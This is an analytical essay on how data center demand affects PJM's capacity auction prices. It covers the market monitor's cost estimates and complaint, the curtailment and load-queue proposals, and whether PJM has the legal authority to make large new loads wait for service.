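On 30 December 2024 Governor Josh Shapiro filed his own complaint at FERC, arguing that the auction's maximum price was unjust and unreasonable. He and PJM settled, and in February 2025 PJM asked FERC to approve a price cap of about $325 per MW-day for the next two auctions, which protected customers from even higher prices. PJM also asked for a floor of about $175 to guarantee power plant owners a minimum price.

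Both limits reduce the monitor's estimate. The cap lowers the actual cost, and the floor raises the cost in the rerun, because the price cannot fall below about $175 however much demand the monitor removes. The complaint therefore gives a second estimate for 2026/27. Without the limits, the auction would have cost $19.29 billion with data centers and about $5.10 billion without them. Data centers would have added $14.2 billion, almost twice the first estimate, and raised the cost by 278%. The cap accounts for $3.2 billion of the gap between the two estimates, and the floor for about $3.7 billion.

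The $7.27 billion figure is the better estimate of what customers will pay because of data centers, since the limits did apply, while the $14.2 billion figure better measures the pressure data centers put on the market. Neither is wrong, but the 278% figure does not reflect customers' actual bills.

The cap held costs down much more in the 2027/28 auction, which the monitor calculated would have cost $9.9 billion more without the limits. The monitor put that increase at 60.4% of the actual cost. Utility Dive reported it as 38% higher, but that figure is the $9.9 billion as a share of the uncapped total.

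In the complaint, the monitor warned that the effect of data centers would grow considerably in the 2028/29 auction, because the limits were due to expire. PJM had planned a cap of about $550 from that year. Hong reports in *PJM 2028/29 Auction Clears at Cap as Supply Shortfall Persists* that PJM instead extended the limits to that auction and the one in December 2026, as state governors had asked. When PJM later simulated the 2028/29 auction without the limits, the price was $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 in the area around Chicago, and the total was $13.3 billion higher than the actual cost. PJM said it does not know how owners would have changed their offers without a cap.

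### Data centers that are not yet built

Most of these costs come from demand that did not exist when PJM held the auctions. The monitor separates "embedded" demand, which is already in PJM's records of past use, from the forecast growth above it. Of the 17,071 MW of data center demand in the 2027/28 auction, 13,018 MW was forecast growth and about 4,050 MW was embedded.

The forecast growth accounts for $6.2 billion in costs. It includes expansion at data centers already running as well as new ones, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association. Utility Dive described the $6.2 billion as the cost of data centers not yet built, which is nearly right but leaves out the expansion.

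This distinction helps explain why press totals differ for the three auctions up to 2027/28. Utility Dive gives $21.3 billion, or 45% of the total cost, which covers only forecast data center growth. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Added $6.5 Billion to Big US Grid's Power Cost* (2026) gives $23.1 billion, or 49%, which also includes existing data centers. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) mistakenly attributes more than $47 billion to unbuilt data centers, but $47.2 billion is the total cost of the three auctions.

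If the forecast growth never arrives, customers will have paid higher prices for nothing. Utilities have recently cut their forecasts, so this is a real possibility. The monitor calls the costs of the first three auctions "irreversible" because those auctions have already set the prices customers will pay until May 2028.

Whether the data centers get built also affects who pays. The monitor's estimates cover the whole increase in auction revenue, and the data centers that get built will pay part of it. By PJM's formula, 17,071 MW of demand requires about 15,800 MW of accredited capacity, which costs around $1.9 billion at the 2027/28 price. If all those data centers were running and paying their share, other customers would pay about $4.6 billion of the $6.5 billion. They would pay nearly all of it if none of the new ones were built.

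The monitor does not always make this distinction. Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed reliability backstop auction design V6* (2026), a memo from June, describes the full $23 billion as costs imposed on existing customers. That is probably too high, unless most of the forecast demand fails to appear. PJM also points out that some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts for capacity. Their customers do not really pay the auction price, so an auction that totals $16.4 billion will cost customers as a whole less than that.

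### "Wealth transfer"

The monitor calls the result a "massive wealth transfer". In the small region above, the data center required 94 MW of new supply, which cost $14,100 a day, but the bill rose by $60,900. The other $46,800 went to owners of plants that had been willing to sell for $100 or less, and who did nothing extra for the money. On this view, most of what customers now pay above the old price buys no additional reliability.

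This money goes to the owners of power plants, not to data centers. In the monitor's view, though, other customers protect data centers against risk. If PJM buys capacity for a data center that is then canceled, someone still has to pay for that capacity. The March report objects to treating other customers as "a free source of insurance for data centers".

The monitor objects to the part of the price increase that comes from a single group of very large customers, not to high prices in general. The same report accepts that capacity will also become more expensive for ordinary customers as market prices come to reflect the cost of new plants. Critics replied that the increase was just supply and demand. According to the American Public Power Association, the monitor answered in June 2025 that this description was misleading because almost all the growth in demand came from data centers and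 the forecasts behind it were unusually uncertain.

"Wealth transfer" is a fair description of what happens in a single auction. But any new demand, such as a car factory or a million heat pumps, has the same effect in a market with one price. The case for treating data centers differently therefore rests on their size, how quickly they are being added, and uncertainty about how many will be built.

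### Rule changes and retirements

Supply, as well as data center demand, changed before the 2025/26 auction. PJM's new accreditation method had lowered the total capacity credited to plants, and owners had been retiring plants for years.

The monitor used to emphasize the market rules. Monitoring Analytics' *2024 Quarterly State of the Market Report for PJM* (2024) attributed the high 2025/26 price mainly to PJM's market design and less to underlying supply and demand. Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) is part of a series that reran the auction to test the effects of particular rules. By June 2025 the monitor was calling data centers the primary reason for the high prices in the same auction.

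Both findings can be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. Suppose that in the small region a low-cost 94 MW plant closes in the year the data center opens. Either change alone would have left the price at $100, but together they raise it to $150. The price returns to $100 in a rerun without the data center, and also in a rerun in which the plant stays open, so each change appears to have caused the whole $50 increase. Reruns can show that a factor was necessary for the high price, but they cannot determine each factor's share of the increase, and adding up the results for several factors can give more than the total increase.

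Based on the monitor's figures, the 2025/26 auction would still have cost roughly $5.4 billion without any data centers, more than double the previous one. So other causes, including Dominion's return to the auction, were enough to raise the bill by a few billion dollars. But data center demand in that auction was about three times the 2,600 MW lost to the accreditation change, and that demand has more than doubled since.

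The research company SemiAnalysis instead blames the design of the auction for most of the rise in bills. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, August 2026) describes the company's attempt to rebuild the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs. It estimates that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its energy model to clients, so it has a commercial interest in showing that PJM's is wrong. Its method is in an annex for subscribers, which makes the estimate hard for others to assess.

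Still, the monitor agrees with part of this criticism. Its March report lists PJM's accreditation method and "unsupported increases in reserve requirements" among the ways PJM has pushed prices up. This slightly weakens its complaint, in which it treats a failure to meet those requirements as proof that PJM cannot serve new data centers reliably. If the requirements are too high, they create some of the shortage and some of the cost that the monitor attributes to data centers.

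An outside assessment largely supports the monitor on the broader point. New Jersey's legislature asked the state's utility regulator to investigate the capacity market, and Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) concluded in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* that data centers are the main driver of the current risk of shortages. They also gave weight to obstacles to new supply, such as getting permits and equipment. Their employer has an interest in low prices for New Jersey's customers, but blaming PJM's rules would have served that interest just as well.

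### Whether high prices bring new plants

Power producers think the market is working as intended, because the high prices that the monitor calls a wealth transfer give companies an incentive to build. *PJM Auction Results Deliver Clear Market Signal*, an industry press release in pv magazine, argued that years of artificially low prices had discouraged construction and that the 2026/27 result showed the grid urgently needed new resources. On this view, politicians who cap the price prolong the shortage. PJM (2026) partly agrees, warning that a cap set below its usual demand curve can reduce investment.

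So far, the high prices have brought in very little new supply. PJM's simulation of the 2028/29 auction found that without the price cap, PJM would have paid $13.3 billion more and bought only 77 MW more capacity. The simulation uses the offers that owners actually made, so it leaves out any plants that a higher price might have attracted. There could not have been many, because a new gas plant would not have been ready in time.

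The longer-term effect is harder to judge. The auction sets a price for one year, but a power plant takes decades to earn its money back, so it is expensive to attract investors with a high price they do not expect to last. Lahvis and colleagues found that one-year prices are not enough to persuade developers to build, partly because nobody knows how much data center demand will materialize or what future auction rules will be. They report that PJM reached a similar conclusion about its own market in May 2026.

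High prices can also keep existing plants open. An owner about to close an old coal plant may change their mind at $325 per MW-day. That is valuable when new plants are years away, and the monitor understates this benefit by describing the extra money as a transfer. The benefit does not justify paying the same high price to every nuclear plant and hydroelectric dam that would have stayed open anyway, but a market with a single price cannot pay it only to the plants that need it.

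### Energy, transmission and the monthly bill

Capacity is only part of an electricity bill. In 2025 it made up 15.8% of wholesale costs in PJM, up from 6.5% in 2024. The share jumped in June, when the 2025/26 capacity price took effect. It averaged 5.4% of the monthly total from January to May and 22.2% from June to December.

Energy costs rose by more than capacity costs in 2025. The wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour went up by $27.15, from $55.52 to $82.67, with energy accounting for $16.69 of the increase and capacity for $9.48. More than half of the rise in energy prices came from fuel and similar running costs. The complaint also attributes higher energy and transmission costs to data centers, which is plausible, since more demand means running more expensive plants. But its dollar estimates cover only capacity, so they don't show that data centers caused the whole rise in bills. *Data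 center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the monitor attributed 9% of all wholesale costs so far that year to data centers. Those costs had risen by 46%, to $56.7 billion.

A large new customer can also lower other customers' bills. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, because a transmission line costs about the same whether it is half full or nearly full. A data center that uses power day and night takes on a share of that cost, which leaves less for everyone else to pay. This works where the grid has spare room and the data center pays for anything built specially for it. It does not help with capacity, where each additional megawatt costs more than the last.

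PJM's recent figures show little sign of such savings. Electricity use grew by 3.4% in 2025, but total transmission spending grew by about 8%, so the transmission cost per megawatt-hour rose by 4.5%. A one-year regional average cannot rule out savings in particular places, and aging lines would have needed replacing anyway. But if data centers are spreading the fixed costs, other expenses have more than offset the savings.

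The effect on bills varies widely among customers. In New Jersey, where customers are fully exposed to PJM's prices, Lahvis and colleagues report that average bills rose by roughly 17% to 20% in 2025, partly because of capacity costs. In a release titled *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices*, Maryland's consumer advocate said it expected the 2026/27 auction to raise many households' bills only slightly, after a much larger increase the year before. It said Baltimore Gas and Electric customers might even pay a little less after certain credits. Industrial customers can face steeper increases. Peter Cavan of Unison Energy estimated that the monthly capacity charge for a 10 MW customer would rise from around $6,000 in 2024 to roughly $70,000 in 2028, Utility Dive reported.

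## Waiting, curtailment and bringing new generation compared

The shortage and much of the cost come from a difference in timing, because many data centers will be ready years before the plants that could supply them. PJM and its stakeholders have considered four main ways to handle the years in between:

- The data center waits in a load queue until there is enough capacity, or skips the queue by bringing new generation. The market monitor proposed this.
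- The data center connects at once as "non-capacity-backed load". It pays nothing for capacity and has to leave the grid first in a shortage. This was PJM's original idea.
- The data center connects at once and has to leave the grid first, but still pays for capacity. PJM's board chose this plan, "connect and manage", in January 2026 and changed some of its terms in July.
- PJM buys new capacity in a backstop procurement. The board chose this as well.

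### PJM's first idea and its retreat

When the fast-track talks opened on 18 August 2025, PJM managers Bresler and Horger (2025) described in *Large Load Additions PJM Conceptual Proposal and Request for Member Feedback* how non-capacity-backed load would work. Before a capacity auction, utilities would ask their large new customers whether any would volunteer to go without capacity. If the supply in the auction fell short of PJM's requirement, PJM would use the volunteers first to cover the gap, then assign the rest to areas in proportion to their new large loads. The utilities would decide which data centers had to go without capacity.

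Those data centers would pay no capacity charges. When supply ran short, they would have to stop drawing from the grid before PJM called on demand response. Developers would get credit for any new generation they brought. The total could not exceed the shortage, and the service would end once supply caught up. Hospitals, police stations and other critical sites would be exempt.

PJM's slides include an example in which the region needs 135,000 MW and has 130,000 MW. Volunteers cover 2,500 MW of the gap. PJM spreads the other 2,500 MW over the remaining 4,500 MW of new load, so each area has to give up capacity for about 56% of its new load. An area with 500 MW of new load would have 278 MW without capacity and 222 MW with ordinary service.

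The drawback is that this would remove the shortage by lowering PJM's requirement to match the supply, without adding generation. The auction price could fall as a result, just when the region needs a high price to attract new plants. In mid-September PJM (2025) agreed with the concerns about market effects, but said it was also worried about operating the system reliably as the new loads arrived. On 1 October it dropped the mandatory part. Horger (2025), in *Large Load Additions CIFP Update*, attributed this to "clear, overall stakeholder concern".

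PJM turned instead to an existing program called price-responsive demand. Customers in the program agree to cut their use whenever the energy price passes a level chosen in advance, and in return they pay nothing for capacity. With some changes to the program's rules, this would be much the same as voluntary non-capacity-backed load. But PJM no longer had a plan for a shortage in which too few customers had volunteered. In November, *PJM CIFP Package Stage 3* (Horger, 2025) still listed who should lose power first as a question for further review. Under the rules then in force, a bad enough shortage would end in a "manual load dump", PJM's term for cutting off customers by force.

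The monitor's complaint does not mention this retreat. On 25 November, Monitoring Analytics wrote that PJM was "currently proposing" to connect data centers whose demand would require curtailments, and cited the mandatory version, which PJM had dropped eight weeks earlier. The monitor's broader point still held, and was arguably stronger, because without an agreed order of curtailment the cuts could fall on anyone.

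PJM had also considered a "large load interconnection queue", which the August slides list among the options it left out of its proposal.

### The monitor's queue and fast track

Monitoring Analytics' *PJM CIFP Proposal* (2025), a memo dated 9 October, describes the queue in more detail than the complaint does. PJM would study each large data center twice, once to see whether the transmission lines could deliver the power and once to see whether the region had enough capacity. A project that failed either test would wait.

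A data center developer that did not want to wait could contract with a power company for a new plant. PJM would study the plant and the data center as quickly as possible and add them to the system at the same time. The plant's accredited capacity would have to cover the data center's demand plus the reserve margin, and there could be no transmission bottleneck between the two.

The monitor also wrote that the plant must match the data center's energy needs in every hour of the year. Taken literally, this is nearly impossible for a single plant, because even gas plants break down and need maintenance. The monitor probably meant that the plant should be "reasonably matched", which is all it asks for elsewhere in the memo.

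One advantage of the proposal over the others is that it hardly depends on the demand forecast. A developer who has paid for a power plant is unlikely to be speculating, so PJM would not have to guess which projects are real. If the data center never opened, the region would have a spare plant.

But waiting does not itself add generation, so if developers chose only to wait, the region would be no closer to having enough supply. The monitor later addressed this problem in a memo for a meeting on 10 June, Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed connect and manage design V1* (2026). It still preferred data centers to bring their own generation, but for those that did not, it now proposed that PJM run a backstop auction large enough to cover their demand plus the reserve margin.

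### Twelve packages and no winner

PJM's members voted on twelve proposals on 19 November 2025. The sponsors included PJM, the monitor, utilities, power producers, consumer advocates, state legislators and demand response companies. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, backed the *Joint Proposal For CIFP LLA* (2025) along with the office of Pennsylvania's governor and the utilities Exelon and PPL. It combined better forecasts, more flexible demand and a limited, voluntary way to bring new generation.

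PJM sorts its voting members into five sectors, and each sector can contribute up to one point to a package's score. A package needed two-thirds of the five points, or about 3.33, to pass, and the vote was only advisory. According to PJM's *Minutes Members Committee Two Hundred Seventy-second Meeting* (2025), the highest score was 2.333, for a package from the Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative. The monitor's package came second with 1.994, followed by PJM's with 1.933 and the Data Center Coalition's with 1.904. The other eight scored between 0.261 and 1.176.

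Support for the monitor's package varied a lot by sector. PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2025) show that large customers and consumer advocates voted 8 to 2 for it, with 10 abstaining. Transmission owners, the utilities that would have had to tell customers to wait, voted 8 to 0 against it. Power plant owners, other suppliers and local distributors contributed the remaining 1.2 points, out of a possible three.

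The queue was one of the more popular proposals in the members' vote, but none came close to passing. Jon Gordon of Advanced Energy United told Utility Dive that the task was "nearly impossible" because the region was already short of supply and large new plants take five to seven years to bring online.

The decision then passed to PJM's board. That same week, Bowring had argued to the board for a load queue and said that treating data centers as demand response was "not a viable solution," according to the minutes (PJM, 2025).

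### The board's letter of 16 January 2026

The board took parts of several packages, at a time when the Energy Department and state governors were pressing a plan of their own. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) contains these decisions:

1. A large load is an addition of at least 50 MW at a single connection point.
2. PJM tightens its checks on large loads, starting with the 2027 forecast.
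3. Large loads may bring their own new generation but do not have to. Plants of more than 250 MW can use an "expedited interconnection track", in which PJM finishes its studies in about 10 months. They must be running within three years of applying, and PJM accepts at most ten a year.
4. Large loads without matching new generation connect anyway and face curtailment first. PJM was to have the rules for this in place by the end of 2026.
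5. PJM starts work on a backstop procurement at once. Its existing rules allowed one only after three capacity auctions in a row had fallen short.
6. PJM reviews whether its markets give investors enough reason to build.
7. PJM asks stakeholders whether to extend the limits on capacity prices.

The board also wrote that "at this time" it would not create a load queue or otherwise limit new connections. It cited federal and state interest in connecting large loads quickly and the states' authority over retail connections. It did not discuss the monitor's argument that PJM already had the power to make data centers wait, although the complaint was still before FERC.

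The board based connect and manage on two packages, one from consumer advocates and the other from state legislators and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. The consumer advocates' package had scored 1.123 and the other 1.012, each a little over half the monitor's score. Under the plan, each company that supplies retail customers compares its new large loads with the new generation secured for them. Any demand not covered by that generation has to come off the grid before PJM uses demand response. PJM decides how many megawatts it needs, and the utilities and states decide which customers to cut.

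Unlike non-capacity-backed load, these data centers would stay in the capacity auction and pay for capacity. The board reasoned that the price would reach its maximum with or without them, so taking them out would only shift their share of the cost to everyone else. The board was probably right about the next auction or two. But keeping them in also meant that a data center would pay the full price for capacity and still be the first to go without power.

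Six months later the board changed its mind about the auction. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) of 27 July renamed connect and manage the "Interim Resource Adequacy Service" and revised its terms so that utilities would have to compensate data centers for the power they gave up, at a rate approved by FERC. From the 2029/30 auction on, PJM would stop buying capacity for large loads that were not already in the 2028/29 forecast, until they brought enough new supply to cover their own demand. Power Magazine adds that PJM would count some affiliated sites within a mile of each other as one load, which makes it harder to stay under 50 MW by splitting a project.

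This brought PJM's position quite close to the monitor's. In both plans, a new data center gets no capacity from the auction until someone adds supply for it, but PJM would let it draw power in the meantime. FERC rejected most of PJM's plan in October 2026.

Also in July, PJM set the initial target for the backstop procurement at the shortfall in the 2028/29 auction, leaving out utilities that supply themselves. PJM's members had backed a different version, in which buyers would sign up voluntarily. Howland (2026), in *PJM stakeholders advance data center backstop procurement plan*, dates a vote for a backstop plan to 30 June. The voluntary version had more than two-thirds support, which none of the packages had reached in November, but the board rejected it because it doubted that volunteers would buy enough.

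### A 500 MW data center ready in 2027

Suppose a developer finishes a 500 MW data center in July 2027, and a gas plant to match it opens in July 2030. By PJM's formula for 2028/29, the data center needs about 470 MW of accredited capacity, which would take roughly 600 MW of average plants to provide. At the latest auction price, that capacity costs about $56 million a year. The table shows what would happen under each plan and uses the January version of connect and manage.

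| | Data center starts | Who goes short before 2030 | Who pays | What can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load queue | 2030 | The data center, which has no grid power at all | The developer, for the plant and for an idle building | The plant is late, or the developer leaves the region |
| Non-capacity-backed load | 2027 | The data center, from June 2028 | The data center, for backup power but not for capacity | Backup runs out, or lower auction prices discourage new plants |
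| Connect and manage | 2027 | The data center, if its utility cuts it off first | The data center, for its share of capacity; other customers, for the higher price | The utility has no legal right to single it out |
| Backstop procurement alone | 2027 | All customers | Electricity suppliers in the area, then whichever customers the state chooses | The data center never opens, and others are left with the contract |

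PJM could not have started non-capacity-backed load before June 2028, so the data center would have had ordinary service in its first year and slightly reduced everyone's reserves. After that, the developer could volunteer all 500 MW as non-capacity-backed load. Otherwise, PJM might assign the data center a share, such as the 278 MW in PJM's example.

Under the load queue, the data center might not have to wait for its own plant. If PJM lowered its forecast or other developers canceled their projects, the region might have spare capacity by 2028 or 2029. That looks more likely after the forecast cuts of autumn 2026 than it did when the monitor filed its complaint.

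The backstop procurement would not help the data center before 2030. According to PJM's *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM planned to choose the winning projects between 22 October and 2 December 2026. A gas plant that took 44 months from the end of that period would open around August 2030. Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, reported that PJM postponed the purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan. The procurement would get the plant ordered, but PJM would still have to decide whether the data center waits for the plant to open or runs in the meantime.

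The plant opens in 2030 in every row, but in practice the rules would affect how hard the developer pushed for it. A company with an idle 500 MW building loses money every day the plant is late, but the delay costs it very little if the building is already connected and loses grid power for only a few hours a year. This is one of the better arguments for the queue. Connect and manage attracts developers because they can run for nearly the whole year without the new plant, which also gives them little incentive to build it.

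The July plan weakens that incentive further, because the data center would receive money for each cut. The board let the states decide which customers would fund the payments. If a state chose households, they would be paying data centers to give up power that nobody had secured for those data centers.

### Whether PJM can order the cuts

The monitor's main objection to curtailment plans, as argued in the complaint, is that PJM has neither the legal power to order cuts nor the means to enforce them. PJM would therefore end up "allocating blackouts", in the words of the October memo.

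The monitor was largely right about PJM's authority. PJM's own board wrote in its January letter that PJM cannot direct individual retail customers to reduce their demand. Howland reported that FERC later found that the July plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction.

The claim about capability is weaker. Bresler and Horger had explained in August that PJM's control room would instruct the utility's control room to open the breaker that connects the data center, and meters would confirm the drop in demand. PJM based this on a national reliability standard that requires utilities to follow such instructions. A site that draws 500 MW has its own high-voltage connection, so cutting it off should be much simpler than cutting 500 MW of demand across hundreds of thousands of homes.

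PJM can therefore order a utility to shed some demand, and the utility can physically disconnect a data center. But there may be no rule that lets the utility cut off the data center instead of its other customers. Such a rule would have to come from a contract or from each state's regulators. In a state without one, the utility might have to spread the cuts across all its customers. Households would then share a shortage that the data center had agreed to bear, and "allocating blackouts" would be a fair description.

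The federal government filled this gap with emergency orders in January and May 2026. The orders suggest officials think such cuts are workable. They also support the monitor's case, since PJM would hardly have needed emergency powers if its own rules had been enough.

"Blackouts" is misleading in another way, though, because the board expected many data centers to switch to their own generators. PJM would need a plan for sharing out cuts under any system, including the monitor's, because the one-in-10 standard allows for an occasional shortage. With a queue, PJM would expect to use the plan less often.

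### How many hours a year

Supporters of connect and manage reply that shortages are rare and short. The board expected curtailments to be infrequent and to last "a limited number of hours during the year", but it did not estimate how many hours.

PJM's August slides contain a calculation of what those hours would cost, and it happens to use a 500 MW data center. At a capacity price of $325 per MW-day, a data center that goes without capacity saves $118,625 per megawatt each year. PJM assumes that a backup generator burns 71 gallons of diesel per megawatt-hour and that diesel costs $4 a gallon, so backup power costs $284 per megawatt-hour. Dividing one by the other gives the break-even point:

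118,625 ÷ 284 ≈ 417 hours a year

If the generators ran for only 50 hours, the data center would come out $52 million ahead each year.

This is an illustration of PJM's own proposal, not an independent study, and the 50 hours are an assumption. As PJM notes, it counts only fuel, not the other costs of running the generators. It also assumes that the generators can carry the full load and that their permits allow them to run that long. But it leaves out the money the data center saves by not buying grid power in those hours, when prices would be very high.

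The result also depends heavily on the capacity price. At the 2024/25 price of $28.92, the break-even point would be only 37 hours. The result does not apply to the January version of connect and manage, where the data center saves nothing because it still pays for capacity. There, 50 hours of diesel would cost about $7 million a year on top of the $56 million for capacity. Most developers would probably pay that rather than leave the building empty.

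Fuel could be a problem in a long emergency. At the consumption rate PJM uses, a 500 MW data center burns 35,500 gallons an hour, or about four tanker trucks' worth. Supplying that much is manageable for an afternoon but much harder for three days of freezing weather, when other data centers need deliveries too.

Some data centers could also reduce their computing. An operator can pause the training of an AI model or move the work to another region, but it cannot easily delay a service that people are using. How much a site can cut therefore depends on what its tenants are running, which the utility may not know.

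The monitor doubts that the cuts would stay rare. In its October memo, it argues that a data center without capacity would have to stop drawing grid power whenever customers who had paid for capacity needed it. These interruptions would not be limited to emergencies or to the time its generators could run. The monitor wrote that they "could be frequent", with about 30,000 MW of new data centers in the forecast.

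A rough calculation supports this. For 2028, PJM has secured about 190,000 MW of installed capacity for a forecast peak of about 166,000 MW. If another 30,000 MW of data centers connected and no new plants opened, the peak would be around 196,000 MW, and PJM would have to cut demand on the hottest days even with every plant running. This case is extreme because some new plants will open, but in July the board expected large loads to grow by about 70,000 MW by 2038, and connect and manage puts no limit on how many can connect without supply. The reply that shortages last only a few hours a year is convincing for the first few thousand megawatts of data centers but gets weaker as more connect.

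PJM has had its own doubts about backup generators as a substitute for power plants. In August it considered a separate accreditation for data centers in demand response, to reflect how long and how reliably their generators can run. The monitor also raised the problem of market power. PJM limits what power plant owners can charge when it has no alternative to them, but it has no such limits for customers who offer to cut their electricity use. A few very large data centers could therefore demand a high price for cuts that PJM could not do without.

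### The cost of waiting

The other reply to the monitor is that a queue would leave finished buildings idle. In the example, the data center would go without grid power for the roughly 26,300 hours between July 2027 and July 2030, even though the grid would have enough power for it in most of them. If it were instead connected and curtailed for 50 hours a year, it would lose 150 hours, or 0.6% of the time. Even at PJM's break-even point of 417 hours a year, it would lose less than 5%.

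That is a large waste, and the monitor does not really address it. It argues that other customers should not have to accept more risk and higher prices to avoid the waste. Connect and manage could reduce the risk to them if utilities reliably cut power to data centers first. The January version would not have protected them from the higher prices, because the data centers stayed in the auction.

The building also sits idle partly because the developer in the example builds first and finds out about the queue afterwards. Projects already under construction when the monitor filed its complaint would have been in that position. A developer who knew the rule in advance, and expected a plant in July 2030, could wait until early 2029 to start building. The data center would still open three years later than it might have, but nobody would have paid for an empty building. The developer could also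 use those three years to build in another region with spare power.

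## The legal argument that PJM may make a data center wait

The market monitor believes PJM already has the power to make large customers wait in a queue, but its complaint cites no rule that mentions one. The monitor infers the power from PJM's duty to keep the grid reliable. That inference is fairly strong for transmission lines but much weaker for generating capacity, which is what PJM is short of.

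### The monitor's reasoning

Monitoring Analytics calls its logic "simple". Put as numbered steps, it is:

1. PJM has a duty to provide reliable service.
2. Service is reliable only if there is enough transmission to deliver the power and enough capacity to cover the customer's demand plus a reserve.
3. No rule authorizes PJM to provide additional service that it knows, or should know, it cannot provide reliably while meeting its obligations to existing customers.
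4. PJM therefore may make a large new data center wait until it can serve it reliably, and should do so.

The monitor relies mainly on a FERC order that defined what a regional grid operator is and on two agreements that govern PJM.

### Order No. 2000

FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), usually called Order No. 2000, sets the minimum requirements for an organization like PJM. In the passage the monitor quotes, FERC wrote that a grid operator must have sole authority to "approve or deny all requests for transmission service" and must be able to "review and approve requests for new interconnections". This passage is the most direct support in the complaint for making data centers wait, because putting a request in a queue temporarily denies it.

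However, the passage is mainly about who decides. Utilities that owned both power lines and power plants could use the lines to favor their own plants, and FERC wanted a neutral operator to take over. A Federal Register summary (2000) lists discriminatory transmission practices among the problems FERC hoped grid operators would address. Giving PJM "sole" authority takes the decision away from the utilities, but it does not establish which reasons justify a denial. Since the requests are for transmission service, the obvious reason would be a lack of transmission.

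The same summary lists four minimum characteristics of a grid operator. One is "short-term reliability", which concerns running the grid from day to day. None of the four covers having enough power plants several years ahead.

Order No. 2000 also requires PJM to follow the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's grids. The monitor cites a NERC principle that operators must plan and run their systems to perform reliably "under normal and abnormal conditions". The principle supports the general duty but is too broad to settle what PJM should do about a particular data center.

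The monitor makes surprisingly little use of the order. It quotes the passage about denying requests in its introduction but cites only the two agreements as the basis of PJM's authority.

### The Reliability Assurance Agreement and the Operating Agreement

The monitor's rule about capacity comes from the Reliability Assurance Agreement. The version PJM (2010) filed is a contract among "load serving entities", the utilities and retail suppliers that buy power for customers. Article 7 covers their reserve requirements, including a reliability charge they must pay and an option to provide capacity themselves. PJM's older version for its western area describes PJM's role as running a capacity market that helps these companies meet their obligations.

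The agreement therefore supports the monitor's view that serving a customer includes having capacity for it, but places much of that duty on the customer's supplier. When a utility adds a data center, the utility's capacity obligation grows, and PJM tries to buy enough capacity for everyone. The monitor cites no clause that lets PJM refuse the data center if the auction doesn't buy enough.

Monitoring Analytics also points to the agreement's definition of a "control area", the territory in which PJM keeps supply and demand in balance. Under that definition, one purpose of the area is to have enough generating capacity to maintain operating reserves. This is a definition, though, and the reserves it mentions are the plants an operator keeps ready on a given day. PJM can have enough of them on nearly every day of a year in which it misses its annual capacity target.

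For transmission, the monitor relies on Schedule 6 of the Operating Agreement, which governs PJM's regional transmission plan. The plan must let the region meet its transmission needs "on a reliable, economic and environmentally acceptable basis". This is good evidence that PJM must plan for reliability, but the stated purpose does not obviously allow PJM to limit those needs instead of adding lines to meet them, as a planner normally would. Another clause requires PJM to comply with the planning standards of NERC and its regional affiliate.

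### What the tariff tells PJM to do with new demand

The monitor claims that no rule authorizes unreliable service. It cites no text for this, but it would be hard to cite text showing that a rule does not exist. However, PJM's tariff contains a procedure for adding demand, which FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) describes in detail.

A company that wants new transmission service sends PJM a request. PJM studies whether the lines are adequate, which upgrades the request would need, what they would cost and when service could start. Requests for long-term guaranteed service go into the same queue as new power plants, so some buyers of transmission already wait.

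An existing transmission customer, such as a utility, can add demand by notifying PJM and amending its service agreement, without having to start the process again. If it needs a new connection point, it must give PJM "as much advance notice as reasonably practicable". Since most data centers connect through a utility, they can normally use this route and avoid the queue. The utility studies the local connection, and PJM checks that any local upgrades would not harm the wider grid.

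As FERC describes them, neither route includes a test of whether the region has enough generation. PJM can reasonably answer the monitor that this procedure is what authorizes it to add a data center, and that the procedure has no exception for a capacity shortage. The monitor's best reply is that whoever wrote the procedure assumed there would be enough capacity. That is probably true, but it suggests that the rules have a gap, while the monitor's argument requires that they already give PJM the power to make a data center wait.

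### A power to approve and a power to refuse

The Joint Consumer Advocates made a stronger version of the argument in a brief of 15 December 2025. They are six offices and organizations from Pennsylvania, Illinois, Maryland, Delaware and Ohio that represent the public in utility cases. They start from the same passage in Order No. 2000 and argue that if PJM has the authority to approve new connections, it must also have the authority to reject or postpone them, because otherwise its approval is "a mere rubber stamp".

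The advocates also address a FERC decision that could weaken their argument. PJM's one-in-10 target comes from a regional reliability standard, and when FERC approved that standard in 2011, it made clear that the standard does not require anyone to build power plants or lines. The advocates accept this but reply that making a data center wait does not require anyone to build anything either, and that it saves the capacity PJM has already bought for existing customers. Their reply shows that a queue would be consistent with the standard, but not that the standard provides for one.

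Their other main argument is that somebody must be able to refuse a connection. States can regulate connections to their local utilities, but they do not consistently consider the effects on the rest of PJM. In many PJM states, the local utility is no longer responsible for generating the power its customers need, so the state relies on PJM for that. If PJM cannot refuse a connection, nobody can do so on behalf of the region. The advocates cite *FERC v. Electric Power Supply Association*, a 2016 decision in which the Supreme Court wrote that wholesale electricity regulation has no "no man's land" that escapes both federal and state authority.

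The argument about approval is persuasive up to a point. PJM must be able to refuse some requests, or reviewing them would be pointless. But that doesn't mean it can refuse them for any reason. A building inspector can reject a house with dangerous wiring, but can't reject a sound one because the town is short of water, unless the town has passed a rule about that. PJM's studies look for problems with the transmission system, so the advocates need a rule that lets PJM refuse a request because there isn't enough generation.

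The argument about the gap has a similar problem. Even if either FERC or the states must have authority over these connections, that does not mean FERC has already given its share to PJM. FERC might have to make a new rule to do so.

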